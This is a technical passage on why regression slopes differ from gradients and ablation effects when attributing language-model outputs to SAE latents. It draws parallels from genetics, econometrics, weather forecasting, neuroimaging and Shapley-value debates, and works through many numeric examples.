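Averaging gradients over the dataset can also misestimate the effect of ablating a rare latent. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on 1% of prompts, where the gradient of the output with respect to it is 2, and an activation of 0 on the rest, where the gradient is 0.1. The average first-order effect of zero-ablation is −0.02. Multiplying the average edit of −0.01 by the average gradient of 0.119 gives about −0.0012, which is too small by a factor of 17. The product omits the covariance between the edit and the gradient, which arises here because the latent is active exactly where the model is sensitive to it. Guo and colleagues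 show that this covariance can exceed the product of the averages when a latent fires rarely, because its activations then vary so much relative to their mean.

### Pooling groups of inputs

A larger dataset reduces the noise, but researchers often enlarge a dataset by mixing different kinds of input. The slope can then reflect differences between those kinds of input instead of the feature's effect.

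Suppose the output is the log-probability of the full answer, which tends to be lower for longer answers. Among prompts with short answers, the feature averages 4 and the output averages −2. Among prompts with long answers, the feature averages 0 and the output averages −10. Within each group, the feature has a variance of 1, and raising it by one unit lowers the output by 1. If the groups are equally large, a regression on all the prompts gives a slope of +1.4, so the score has the wrong sign for every prompt. The regression gives the within-group slope of −1 a weight of 0.2 and the slope of 2 between the group means a weight of 0.8.

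This is why Guo and colleagues fitted their probes within groups. In pooled fits, differences between groups accounted for a median of 63% of the coefficient for GPT-2, 82% for both Gemma models and 66% for Llama 3.1 8B.

A researcher can remove the differences between groups by pooling only the variances and covariances within them. This fixes the sign in the example, but the resulting slope is still an average over groups. Guo and colleagues write it as

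$$\beta_{\text{pool}} = \sum_k q_k \beta_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{\omega_k \sigma_k^2}{\sum_l \omega_l \sigma_l^2}$$

where $\beta_k$ is the slope in group k, $\sigma_k^2$ is the feature's variance in that group, and $\omega_k$ is a weight based on the group's size. Groups in which the feature varies more therefore count for more.

Suppose two groups have equal $\omega_k$. In the first, the feature has a standard deviation of 3 and a slope of 0. In the second, it has a standard deviation of 1 and a slope of 2. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the pooled slope is 0.2. For a prompt from the second group, the pooled slope understates the effect of a unit change by a factor of ten. If the feature were constant in the second group, that group would get no weight, however strongly the model depended on the feature there.

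Groups in which the feature varies more give more precise slopes, so if all the groups have the same true slope, weighting them by variance gives the most precise combined estimate. If the slopes differ, the weighting has no special relevance to any particular prompt. When Guo and colleagues compare a pooled coefficient with gradients, they average the gradients with the same weights, so a mismatch in weighting can't produce the gap between the coefficient and the averaged gradient.

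A linear regression can have a high $R^2$ even when it approximates the true relationship poorly. Shalizi generated data from a square-root curve with a little noise and fitted straight lines to three samples covering different ranges. Their $R^2$ values were 0.92, 0.70 and 0.77. One line fitted to all three samples together had an $R^2$ of 0.96, although it was not a good approximation anywhere in particular.

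### Lewontin's argument

Geneticists had a version of this dispute in the 1970s over heritability, the share of a trait's variance in a population that comes from genetic differences. Some writers took high heritability to mean that changing people's environment would have little effect on the trait. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that this inference is a fallacy. A trait can have a heritability of 1 and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. He pointed out that inborn errors of metabolism would otherwise be incurable.

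Lewontin's argument starts from a single event. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar while his partner does all the laying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick is a senseless way to divide the credit. Lewontin thought it made no more sense to split a person's height into inches due to genes and inches due to the environment, because causes that interact have no quantitative shares to assign.

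Scientists got around the difficulty by changing the question. Instead of dividing up a person's height, they divided up its deviation from the population mean:

$$Y - \mu = (G - \mu) + (E - \mu) + GE + e$$

In this equation, $G$ is the average height of everyone with the same genotype, $E$ is the average height of everyone in the same environment, $GE$ is the interaction and $e$ is what remains. Centred contributions have almost the same form, because they split an output's deviation from its mean into one term per feature and a residual.

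Lewontin objects that the terms depend on who is in the population. $G$ is an average over the environments people live in, and $E$ is an average over the genotypes they have. Genetic variance may be small because genes hardly affect the trait, or because everyone carries the same version of an important gene. An analysis of variance can't distinguish these cases, just as a regression can't distinguish an irrelevant feature from a constant one.

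Removing a source of variation can increase the total variance, as in the sentiment model $F = 2a - 4ab$. In the balanced dataset, the output has a variance of 2, and praise by itself explains none of it. If we add praise to every review, so that it no longer varies, half the outputs become 2 and half become −2, and the variance rises to 4. If we instead remove praise from every review, the variance falls to zero. A feature's share of explained variance therefore doesn't even predict how fixing the feature would change the total variance.

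Lewontin wanted researchers to study the "norm of reaction", a table giving the trait for each combination of genotype and environment. He noted that we can't measure it for complex human traits, since nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. Researchers can do this with fruit flies, and the survival curves of different genotypes crossed as the temperature changed. For a neural network, the function $F$ corresponds to this table, and a researcher can evaluate it at any combination of feature values, so relying on variances is much harder to justify for networks than for people.

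Lewontin allowed an exception for cases where the effects of genes and environment simply add up. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and the makeup of the population doesn't matter. Some geneticists defended additivity as a first approximation, comparing it to keeping only the first terms of a Taylor series. Lewontin replied that such an approximation holds only near the point of expansion, which for an analysis of variance is the population mean. A gradient also gives a first-order approximation, but around the input we want to explain.

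Part of the argument needs qualifying when applied to models. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring the distinction between effects and measurable factors. We can know that plant varieties differ in yield across locations without knowing which genes or soil conditions are responsible. This gap is smaller for a network, because the researcher chooses the features and measures them directly.

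Lewontin's claim about single events implies that there is no uniquely correct way to divide the output between interacting features, but the effect of removing each feature is still well defined. When $F = x_1 x_2$ and both features equal 1, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the two effects add up to twice the output.

### Population questions and single predictions

Defenders of standardized measures reply that some questions are about spread. Hopper (2015), in *Odds per Adjusted Standard Deviation*, asks how well different risk factors, whether continuous or binary, distinguish people with a disease from people without it. A factor that is the same for nearly everyone can't distinguish many people, however harmful it is, so a measure that ignored its spread wouldn't show how well it distinguishes them. *A Note On Standardized Coefficients as Structural Parameters* goes further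 and argues that theory sometimes requires comparing standardized coefficients, even when the question is whether a causal process is the same in two populations.

Lewontin accepted that variance components can be useful for predicting how fast selection can change a population, although he thought a simple split into genes and environment was too coarse even for that. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that one factor can be responsible for more of the variation in a population than another, even though it makes no sense to apportion credit in a single case. But he considers analysis of variance a poor tool for measuring this.

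Hopper's reply seems right for the question he asks, and for a language model the equivalent would be which latents account for most of the variation in confidence across a set of prompts. It doesn't extend to a single prediction. For independent features in a linear model, the variance that a feature explains is the average of its squared centred contribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_j(x)^2] = \beta_j^2 \, \text{Var}(x_j)$$

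A feature's variance share indicates how large its contributions tend to be on a randomly drawn input. This helps estimate how much the feature will contribute on a prompt nobody has examined yet. Once the prompt is available, the feature's value on it can be computed directly, so the estimate is no longer needed.

The guess can be far off, as it is for the rare latent in the table. Its contributions have a root-mean-square size of about 0.1, but on a prompt where it fires, its contribution is 0.99. Similarly, cyanide explains almost none of the variation in lifespan across a country because hardly anyone swallows it, but a doctor shouldn't rule it out for that reason when treating someone who has.

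Variance share can also overstate a feature's contribution to a prediction. A feature with a large share contributes nothing on an input where it equals its mean. In a linear model, the feature's coefficient and its value on the input are enough to correct both errors. They are not enough when features interact, because a feature's effect then depends on the other features. For example, the same praise can add 2 to one review's sentiment score and subtract 2 from another's.

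## What a regression coefficient measures when the model is nonlinear

In a nonlinear model, the effect of a small change in a feature varies across inputs, but a least-squares fit gives the feature a single slope. With one feature, that slope is a weighted average of the model's local slopes, and the weights depend only on the distribution of the feature's values in the dataset.

### A weighted average of slopes

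Suppose the output depends on one feature $x$, whose values lie between $a$ and $b$. We can build up the output from its derivative:

$$F(x) = F(a) + \int_a^b F'(t)\,\mathbf{1}(x > t)\,dt$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(x > t)$ equals 1 if $x$ is above $t$ and 0 otherwise. The regression slope is $\text{Cov}(x, F)/\text{Var}(x)$. Substituting the integral for $F$ and taking the covariance inside it gives

$$\beta = \int_a^b F'(t)\,w(t)\,dt, \qquad w(t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x - \bar{x})\,\mathbf{1}(x > t)\big]}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

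Yitzhaki (1996), in *On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics*, described the regression slope as a weighted average of the slopes between adjacent data points. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, gives the continuous version shown above and notes that the weights add up to 1, peak at the mean and fall to zero at the ends of the range.

The weights add up to 1 because the slope and the derivative are both 1 when $F(x) = x$. The weight is largest at the mean because of how it changes as $t$ rises. When $t$ passes a data point, that point's term, which has the sign of $x - \bar{x}$, drops out of the expectation. Losing a negative term from a point below the mean raises the weight, and losing a positive term from a point above the mean lowers it.

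The weights are also never negative. *Empirical Decomposition of the IV-OLS Gap with Heterogeneous and Nonlinear Effects* (2021) proves this by drawing two inputs at random. The numerator of $w(t)$ equals the average distance between them, counting only the draws in which the first input is above $t$ and the second is below it.

For the toy model $F = x^2$ with inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the calculation looks like this:

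| Interval | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of F across the interval | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Multiplying and adding gives 4, which is the regression slope.

The weights don't have to match the distribution of the data. An appendix to *Weak-disorder limit at criticality for directed polymers on hierarchical graphs* (2019), a paper on random polymers, describes how to sample from the same weights by picking a data point with probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean, then picking a point uniformly between it and the mean. If every input is either −1 or 1, the weight is spread evenly from −1 to 1, even though there are no inputs in between.

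Squaring the distance also gives extreme values a lot of influence. An input ten standard deviations from the mean counts as much as a hundred inputs one standard deviation away. Yitzhaki objected to this weighting in regressions of household spending on income, because the high-income groups largely determine the slope.

### Gaussian features and Stein's lemma

For a Gaussian (normal) feature with variance $\sigma^2$, the density $p$ satisfies $p'(x) = -(x - \bar{x})\,p(x)/\sigma^2$. The numerator of the weight is therefore

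$$\int_t^\infty (x - \bar{x})\,p(x)\,dx = \sigma^2 p(t)$$

Dividing by the variance leaves $w(t) = p(t)$, so the regression weights each local slope $F'(t)$ by the density of inputs at $t$. The regression slope then equals the average gradient, $\mathbb{E}[F'(x)]$.

Only a Gaussian feature has this property for every smooth model. Preminger and Shalit (2002), in *Normality Is a Necessary and Sufficient Condition*, prove this for Yitzhaki's weights and suggest using it as a test of normality. The same result appears in probability theory. *Stein's method and the zero bias transformation* uses the formula for $w(t)$ to define a new distribution from the original one, and the mean-zero normal is the only distribution this leaves unchanged.

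Stein's lemma extends the result to several features. If the features are jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\text{Cov}(x, F) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla F(x)]$$

The left-hand side is the vector of slopes from a joint regression on all the features, and the right-hand side is the average gradient. The features may be correlated, as long as the regression includes every feature that the output depends on. Guo and colleagues credit Brillinger (1983) and Stoker (1986) with using the lemma to recover an average gradient from a regression.

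### Cubic and quadratic examples

Take $F = x^3$, with inputs spread symmetrically around zero. The regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[x^4]/\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, and the average gradient is $3\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$.

| Distribution of x | Regression slope | Average gradient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Standard Gaussian | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |

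The two-point case, an example from Guo and colleagues, has the same mean, variance and average gradient as the Gaussian case, but its slope is a third as large.

Even when the slope equals the average gradient, it is a poor estimate of the gradient at most individual inputs. In the Gaussian case both are 3, but the gradient at $x$ is $3x^2$, which is 0 at $x = 0$ and 3 at $x = 1$. Slightly more than half of the inputs have a gradient below 1.5, and only about 5% have a gradient within 10% of the average.

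The next table compares the predictions for mean-ablation, which here sets $x$ to zero.

| Input x | Actual change in output | Gradient at x times edit | Regression slope times edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.001 | −0.003 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | −8 | −24 | −6 |

The gradient always overestimates the effect of moving $x$ to zero by a factor of three, because the curve flattens on the way. The regression estimate is 300 times too large at $x = 0.1$, but at $x = 2$ it is much closer than the gradient estimate, because the regression slope of 3 happens to be near the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 4. For a small step, the gradient is still far more accurate, as it was in the toy model.

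With $F = x^2$ and data symmetric about zero, the regression slope is zero. The gradient is $2x$, which is nonzero everywhere except at $x = 0$. The average gradient is also zero, so the regression estimates it correctly, but this average doesn't show how $x$ affects the output at individual inputs. At $x = 3$, mean-ablation lowers the output by 9, while both the slope and the average gradient predict no change.

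For data that aren't symmetric around zero, the slope of $x^2$ is

$$\beta = 2\bar{x} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x - \bar{x})^3]}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

and the average gradient is $2\bar{x}$. The extra term measures skew, and it is zero for the symmetric inputs of the toy model. A long tail of high values makes the regression slope larger than the average gradient.

### Interactions

Interactions alone don't make the regression slope differ from the average gradient. If $F = x_1 x_2$ and the features are independent, the slope for $x_1$ is the mean of $x_2$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so its average is also the mean of $x_2$. The two match for any distribution of independent features because the output is linear in $x_1$ when $x_2$ is fixed. The praise and negation model has the same structure, which is why the coefficient of praise equalled its average gradient at every frequency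 of negation.

When the output is also curved in $x_1$, the slope again depends on the regression weights. Kunievsky extends the weighted-average result to a regression with several features. For each combination of the other features, the weights over $x_1$ have the same form as before, and combinations in which $x_1$ varies more get more weight. The slope is exactly this weighted average if the mean of $x_1$, given the other features, is linear in them.

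If that mean is not linear, the slope may not be an average of derivatives. Suppose $F = x_2^2$ and $x_1 = x_2^2 + u$, where $x_2$ is a standard Gaussian and $u$ is independent noise with variance 1. A joint regression on $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives $x_1$ a slope of 2/3. The gradient of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ is zero on every input, so no weighted average of it could equal 2/3. The regression controls for $x_2$ but not for its square, and $x_1$ acts as a noisy substitute for the square. Kunievsky concludes that researchers choosing control variables should worry more about how the controls relate to the feature of interest than about how they affect the outcome.

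Some estimators remove part of the weighting. *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018) studies a slope averaged over combinations of the control variables, with each combination weighted by how common it is and not by how much the feature varies there. Within each combination, though, values near the feature's mean still count most.

### Thresholds

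If the model has a threshold, the regression slope can differ from the average gradient, even when the features are Gaussian. Let $F$ be 1 when a standard Gaussian $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The regression slope is about 0.4, but the average gradient is zero because the gradient is zero wherever it exists.

Stein's lemma therefore needs more than a gradient at almost every input. *A comment on Stein's unbiased risk estimate for reduced rank estimators* (2017) makes this point with a different function, which returns a value unchanged if it is large enough and zero otherwise. The version of the lemma in *Learning Combinations of Sigmoids Through Gradient Estimation* (2017) asks only for a gradient almost everywhere and a finite average, which is too weak because the step function meets both conditions and the lemma fails for it. The lemma does hold if there is a limit on how steep the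 function can be, so it still applies to functions with kinks, such as ReLU networks.

Even when a function is continuous and satisfies the lemma, a steep section can make its average gradient hard to estimate from a sample. If we replace the step with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the gradient is 50 on the ramp and zero elsewhere, and its average is about 0.4, as the lemma requires. But only 0.8% of inputs lie on the ramp, so there is a 45% chance that a sample of 100 inputs includes none of them and has an average gradient of zero. A regression on the same sample would still give a slope near 0.4, because the slope depends on the difference between outputs on the two sides of the ramp.

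Many SAEs contain a threshold. The JumpReLU activation function, for example, sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a cutoff. Guo and colleagues point out that this threshold affects only the size of an ablation edit. The gradient is taken through the computation that follows the edited activations, which is smooth in the four models they studied. But if the regression uses the latent's activation as its feature, the threshold changes that feature's distribution.

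### Why SAE latents are far from Gaussian

A Gaussian feature is continuous and symmetric around its mean. A typical SAE latent is never negative, equals exactly zero on most inputs and is large on a few. If a latent is 1 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.1. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation would be negative 46% of the time. The latent's skewness is about 10 and its kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) is about 98, compared with 0 and 3 for a Gaussian.

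For a latent that is either 0 or 1, the regression weights the gradient of $F$ uniformly between 0 and 1, so the slope is $F(1) - F(0)$. If $F = x^2$ and the latent fires on 1% of prompts, the slope is 1 and the average gradient over prompts is 0.02. If the output depends on nothing else, zero-ablating the latent where it fires lowers the output by 1, which matches the slope. The local gradient there is 2, twice the true effect. In a language model, the output also depends on everything else in the prompt, so the slope can be far from the latent's effect on any one prompt.

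The regression does worse when the latent's activation varies. Suppose a latent is 0 on 99% of prompts, 1 on 0.5% and 9 on 0.5%, and the output rises with a slope of 1 until the activation reaches 2, then stays flat. About 88% of the regression weight falls between 1 and 9, where there are no activations and the output is mostly flat, so the regression slope is 0.23.

| Activation | Actual change under zero-ablation | Local gradient times edit | Regression slope times edit | Average gradient times edit |
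|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.23 | −1.0 |
| 9 | −2 | 0 | −2.1 | −9.0 |

The average gradient is close to 1 because the latent is off on nearly every prompt, where the gradient is 1. This average works for the weaker activation but fails badly for the stronger one. The regression has the opposite pattern because the strong activations dominate its slope.

Guo and colleagues avoid the spike at zero by using the dot product $d_j \cdot h$ as the feature instead of the latent's activation. The dot product varies from prompt to prompt even where the latent is off, and its distribution over a large dataset might be closer to Gaussian. But they fit their regressions in groups of at most eleven prompts, and a distribution over so few points is never Gaussian. The part of the gap that comes from using a slope in place of the average gradient, which they call the Stein residual, was comparable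 in size to the coefficient itself.

### What a high R² guarantees

$R^2$ fixes the average squared error of the fitted outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[e(x)^2] = (1 - R^2)\,\text{Var}(F)$$

If $R^2 = 0.99$ and the output has a standard deviation of 1, the root-mean-square residual is 0.1. At most 4% of inputs can then have a residual larger than 0.5, because a larger share would raise the mean squared residual above 0.01.

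Slopes have no similar guarantee. In the cubic examples, the regression slope is a third of the average gradient for the two-point data, where $R^2$ is 1, and exactly equals the average gradient for the Gaussian data, where $R^2$ is lowest.

Adding a small, rapid oscillation to a linear function can change the gradient greatly while barely changing $R^2$. Take $F = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$, where $x$ is a standard Gaussian. A line with a slope of 1 explains about 99.5% of the variance. But the gradient, $1 + 10\cos(100x)$, ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative for about 47% of inputs, so on those inputs the regression gives the wrong sign for the effect of a very small change in $x$. The regression still predicts the effect of zero-ablation to within 0.1 on every input, because the sine term never changes the output by more than 0.1.

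More generally, the error in predicting a change from $x$ to $x'$ is the difference between two residuals:

$$F(x') - F(x) - \beta \cdot (x' - x) = e(x') - e(x)$$

A high $R^2$ therefore helps if both points are typical of the dataset. If the features are independent and an intervention replaces one feature's value with its value on another randomly chosen input, the edited input is as typical as any other. The root-mean-square error of the prediction is then at most twice the root-mean-square residual. If the features are correlated, the same swap can produce a combination of values that never occurs in the dataset, and $R^2$ does not measure the residual there.

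Small residuals would imply accurate slopes if the curvature were bounded. For a single feature, if the residual never exceeds $\varepsilon$ and the second derivative never exceeds $M$, both in absolute value, the slope error is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon M}$ everywhere. $R^2$ alone gives neither bound, since it limits only the average squared residual.

A bound on curvature also doesn't help with directions in which the data don't vary. Guo and colleagues give an example with two prompts. We can choose any direction perpendicular to the difference between their activations and add to the model's function a linear term along that direction. If the term is zero at the first prompt, it is also zero at the second, so both outputs stay the same. The curvature doesn't change either, but steering along that direction can now have an effect of any size or sign.

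Any regression on more activation coordinates than there are prompts reproduces every output exactly, with an $R^2$ of 1, unless the prompts' activations happen to be linearly related. Its slopes describe a flat surface through the observed points, just as a chord joins two points on a curve. The model's gradients at those points can be quite different.

### Ensemble gradients in engineering and weather forecasting

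Engineers also use regression slopes as gradients to optimise a simulation that provides no derivatives. In ensemble optimisation, first used to plan oil production, they draw many settings of the well controls from a Gaussian distribution and simulate the reservoir with each. They then regress the simulated result on the settings and move the controls in the direction of the slopes.

Because the engineers choose the distribution, they can make it Gaussian so that Stein's lemma applies. In *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation*, Raanes, Stordal and Lorentzen (2023) prefer this justification to the usual one, which approximates the simulator by the first terms of a Taylor series. The lemma is exact for large ensembles, and it shows that the regression estimates "the average gradient – not the gradient at a point".

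Averaging can help with optimisation. The average gradient is the gradient of a blurred version of the objective, in which each value is an average over nearby settings. Raanes and colleagues illustrate this with the Rastrigin function, a standard test surface, where blurring smooths out the many local minima in which an optimiser can get stuck. Near a good solution, an engineer can reduce the spread of the settings so that the slopes describe a smaller neighbourhood. The spread can't be adjusted this way in a dataset of ordinary prompts, but it can in a regression on perturbed copies of one input.

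Weather forecasters have both gradient-based and regression-based measures of sensitivity. An adjoint model works backwards through a single forecast to compute the gradient of some quantity, such as the pressure in a storm, with respect to the initial conditions. Ensemble sensitivity is the slope from regressing that quantity on one initial variable across many forecasts. The University of Washington thesis *The nature of adjoint sensitivities with respect to model parameters* found that the gradients depend strongly on the model's resolution. As the spacing between grid points fell from 216 km to 24 km, the gradients grew larger and varied over shorter distances, and the linear approximation became less accurate.

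A weather model usually has far more initial variables than an ensemble has forecasts, so forecasters often fit a separate regression for each variable. The slope for temperature at one location then includes the effects of everything that tends to vary with it, such as nearby temperatures.

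## Correlated features and the gap between regression and causal effect

The clearest example of correlated features making a regression slope differ from a causal effect is the earlier case of two features that are equal on every input. If the model depends only on the second, so $F(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, regressing the output on $x_1$ gives a slope of 1, although changing $x_1$ alone does nothing. The model is linear, so curvature can't explain the error, and a larger dataset wouldn't fix it if the two features stayed equal.

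Separate regressions also count the same effect twice. On an input where both features are 3 above their means, each gets a centred contribution of 3, although the output is only 3 above its mean.

Two features can be correlated without either one causing the other. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya et al., 2019) gives the example of neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar colours, although one could be recoloured without changing the rest. Similarly, SAE latents at the same layer all depend on the prompt and the earlier layers, so two latents may always fire together, but ablating one removes only its own direction from the activations.

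### Omitted-variable bias

For a linear model $F = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, a regression on $x_1$ alone gives

$$\beta_1 = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_1, F)}{\text{Var}(x_1)} = w_1 + w_2 \, \frac{\text{Cov}(x_1, x_2)}{\text{Var}(x_1)}$$

The fraction on the right is the slope from regressing $x_2$ on $x_1$, which is how much higher $x_2$ tends to be when $x_1$ is one unit higher. Statisticians call the whole second term omitted-variable bias. In the example with identical features, $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 1$ and the fraction is 1, so the slope from regressing the model's output on $x_1$ is entirely bias.

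The bias can also reverse the sign. If $F = -x_1 + 2x_2$, and $x_2$ is on average 0.8 higher for each unit of $x_1$, the slope of $F$ on $x_1$ is $-1 + 1.6 = 0.6$. Higher values of $x_1$ go with higher outputs on average, but raising $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed lowers the output.

When a regression omits many features, the bias is the sum of one term per omitted feature. A hundred omitted features, each with a weight of 0.1 and a slope of 0.1 on $x_1$, would add 1 to the coefficient. This is a concern for SAE latents, because a researcher who fits a separate regression for each latent omits thousands of others from each one.

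### Adding the other features

A regression that includes every feature removes this bias from a linear model if the features vary separately. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, any two slopes that add up to 1 fit perfectly, such as (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9). Software that chooses the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients returns 0.5 for each feature, which is wrong for both.

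If the model is exactly linear, one extra input on which the features differ is enough to recover the correct slopes. In practice there are residuals, and the slopes are very sensitive to these residuals when features almost coincide, a problem known as collinearity. A correlation of 0.99 between two features multiplies the standard error of each slope by about 7 compared with uncorrelated features, according to the formula for the sampling variance of a coefficient.

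For a neural network, the residuals come partly from curvature, and collinearity can turn a little curvature into a large error that more data won't remove. Suppose the model reads only $x_2$, with $F = x_2 + 0.2x_2^2$, and the dataset also contains an unread feature $x_1 = x_2 + 0.1x_2^2$. If $x_2$ is a standard Gaussian, the two features have a correlation of 0.99. On every input,

$$F = 2x_1 - x_2$$

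so the joint regression gives $x_1$ a slope of 2 and $x_2$ a slope of −1, with an $R^2$ of 1. The true effect of $x_1$ is zero, and the average gradient with respect to $x_2$ is 1. The small difference between the features happens to track the curvature of the model, and the regression uses it to fit that curvature.

A full regression is even harder with language models. There are usually more latents than prompts, so many sets of slopes fit equally well. Guo and colleagues also mention that an SAE can split one concept across several latents, which then tend to vary together. Even a regression on every latent at one token omits the other tokens and whatever part of the activations the SAE fails to reconstruct.

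### Weights, patterns and suppressor variables

Neuroscientists had met this problem in models that decode a mental state from many recording channels. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish the weights of such a model from its activation pattern. The weights $w$ are the numbers by which the model multiplies the channels. The pattern describes how each channel varies with the model's output. For $F = w \cdot x$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its entries are

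$$\text{Cov}(x_j, F) = (\Sigma w)_j$$

A feature can have a large weight and a pattern entry of zero. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient has a disease ($z = 1$) or not ($z = -1$). A blood test gives $x_1 = z + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the effect of a recent meal. The patient also reports the meal, which gives $x_2 = \eta$. The model $F = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly. The meal is unrelated to the disease, so $x_2$ alone is useless for diagnosis, but subtracting it removes the meal's effect from the blood test. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

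The table compares this model with the earlier one, assuming that $\eta$ and the identical features have a variance of 1.

| Model | Feature | Weight | Pattern entry | Slope from a regression on that feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical features, $F = x_2$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood test, $F = x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1$ (test result) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| | $x_2$ (meal) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

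The slope in the last column is the pattern entry divided by the feature's variance. So a researcher who regresses a language model's output on one latent at a time estimates a pattern rather than weights.

The weight correctly gives the effect of an edit to the model's input. If we raise the recorded meal by 1 and leave the test result alone, the output falls by 1, as the weight of −1 implies. But it would be a mistake to infer from the weight that eating prevents the disease. A real meal would raise $x_1$ and $x_2$ together and leave the output unchanged.

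Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They analyse a version of the problem in which both features contain Gaussian noise with correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and only $x_1$ contains the signal. The weights of the best possible classifier then satisfy

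$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c \, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this ratio is about −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only informative feature. The gradient of a linear model equals its weights, so it also assigns importance to the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues show that tests that remove a feature or shuffle its values across inputs do the same. The activation pattern, however, gives the suppressor exactly zero.

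Earlier simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) showed similar behaviour in many attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, a widely used package for Shapley values. According to the same paper, it is hard to estimate how much suppressors distort explanations in practice, and the amount may differ considerably between fields.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that changing a suppressor can alter a model's output without affecting the real-world target. This is a good reason not to treat an attribution as medical advice. But attributing importance to a suppressor isn't a defect when the aim is to understand the model, since the model does use the reported meal. Setting $x_2$ to zero on every input would change the output to $z + \eta$ and make the diagnoses worse. Similarly, a latent that cancels interference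 from other latents could have no correlation with the output and still matter when ablated, and a search based on patterns would miss it.

Which quantity to use therefore depends on the task. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates before deciding where to remove tissue. Relying on weights would be dangerous there, because channels that only cancel noise can have large weights. Patterns also need careful interpretation, because factors such as class labels and correlations between sources can affect their signs. For this reason, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts its decoder's weights into patterns but uses only the absolute values.

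### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

The same disagreement arises over Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features. To compute them, one has to decide what the model's expected output is when only a set $S$ of features is known. There are two main answers:

$$\text{conditional: } \mathbb{E}[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \qquad \text{interventional: } \mathbb{E}[F(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$$

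The conditional version fills in the unknown features $X_{\bar{S}}$ with values that tend to occur with the known ones. The interventional version draws them from their overall distribution regardless of the known values, as if someone had set the known features by hand.

The model $F = x_2$ has two identical features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its mean. Under the conditional version, learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output by 0.5, because it reveals $x_2$, and learning it second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ a score of 0.25, and $x_2$ gets the same. The interventional version gives 0 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$.

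Weaker correlations shift less credit between features than a perfect correlation does. Chen and colleagues use the model $F = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), where the features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, and $x_1$ is independent of both, the conditional values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

For a linear model with Gaussian features, the centred contribution of feature j in a regression on that feature alone is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid x_j] - \mathbb{E}[F]$, which is the credit the conditional version gives the feature when it comes first in the order. In a joint regression, the feature's centred contribution equals its interventional value.

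#### The case for interventional values

Janzing and colleagues argue that the conditional version is conceptually wrong. In their account, attribution should measure how an algorithm's inputs cause its output, and an input the algorithm doesn't read has no effect on that output. They add that setting one input leaves the others at their usual distribution, so the interventional expectation follows directly from the definition of an intervention. The SHAP paper proposed the conditional version in theory and used the interventional one as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional one correct.

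They also compared the versions numerically. In one test, they repeatedly chose four features from a dataset of smartphone motion recordings, fitted a linear model that predicts one of them from the other three, and computed both kinds of Shapley value. The interventional values were closer to the true contributions, which they defined as the weight times the feature's departure from its mean. The interventional version gives that same quantity for a linear model, so the test shows how far apart the versions are on real data but not which definition to prefer.

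The conditional version can also reward duplication. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) studies markets in which sellers provide data for a forecast and are paid based on Shapley values. If two sellers offer identical features, each gets half the revenue. If one of them submits a second copy under a false name, that seller's share rises to two thirds, although the forecast is no better. Falconer and colleagues remove this incentive by switching to interventional values.

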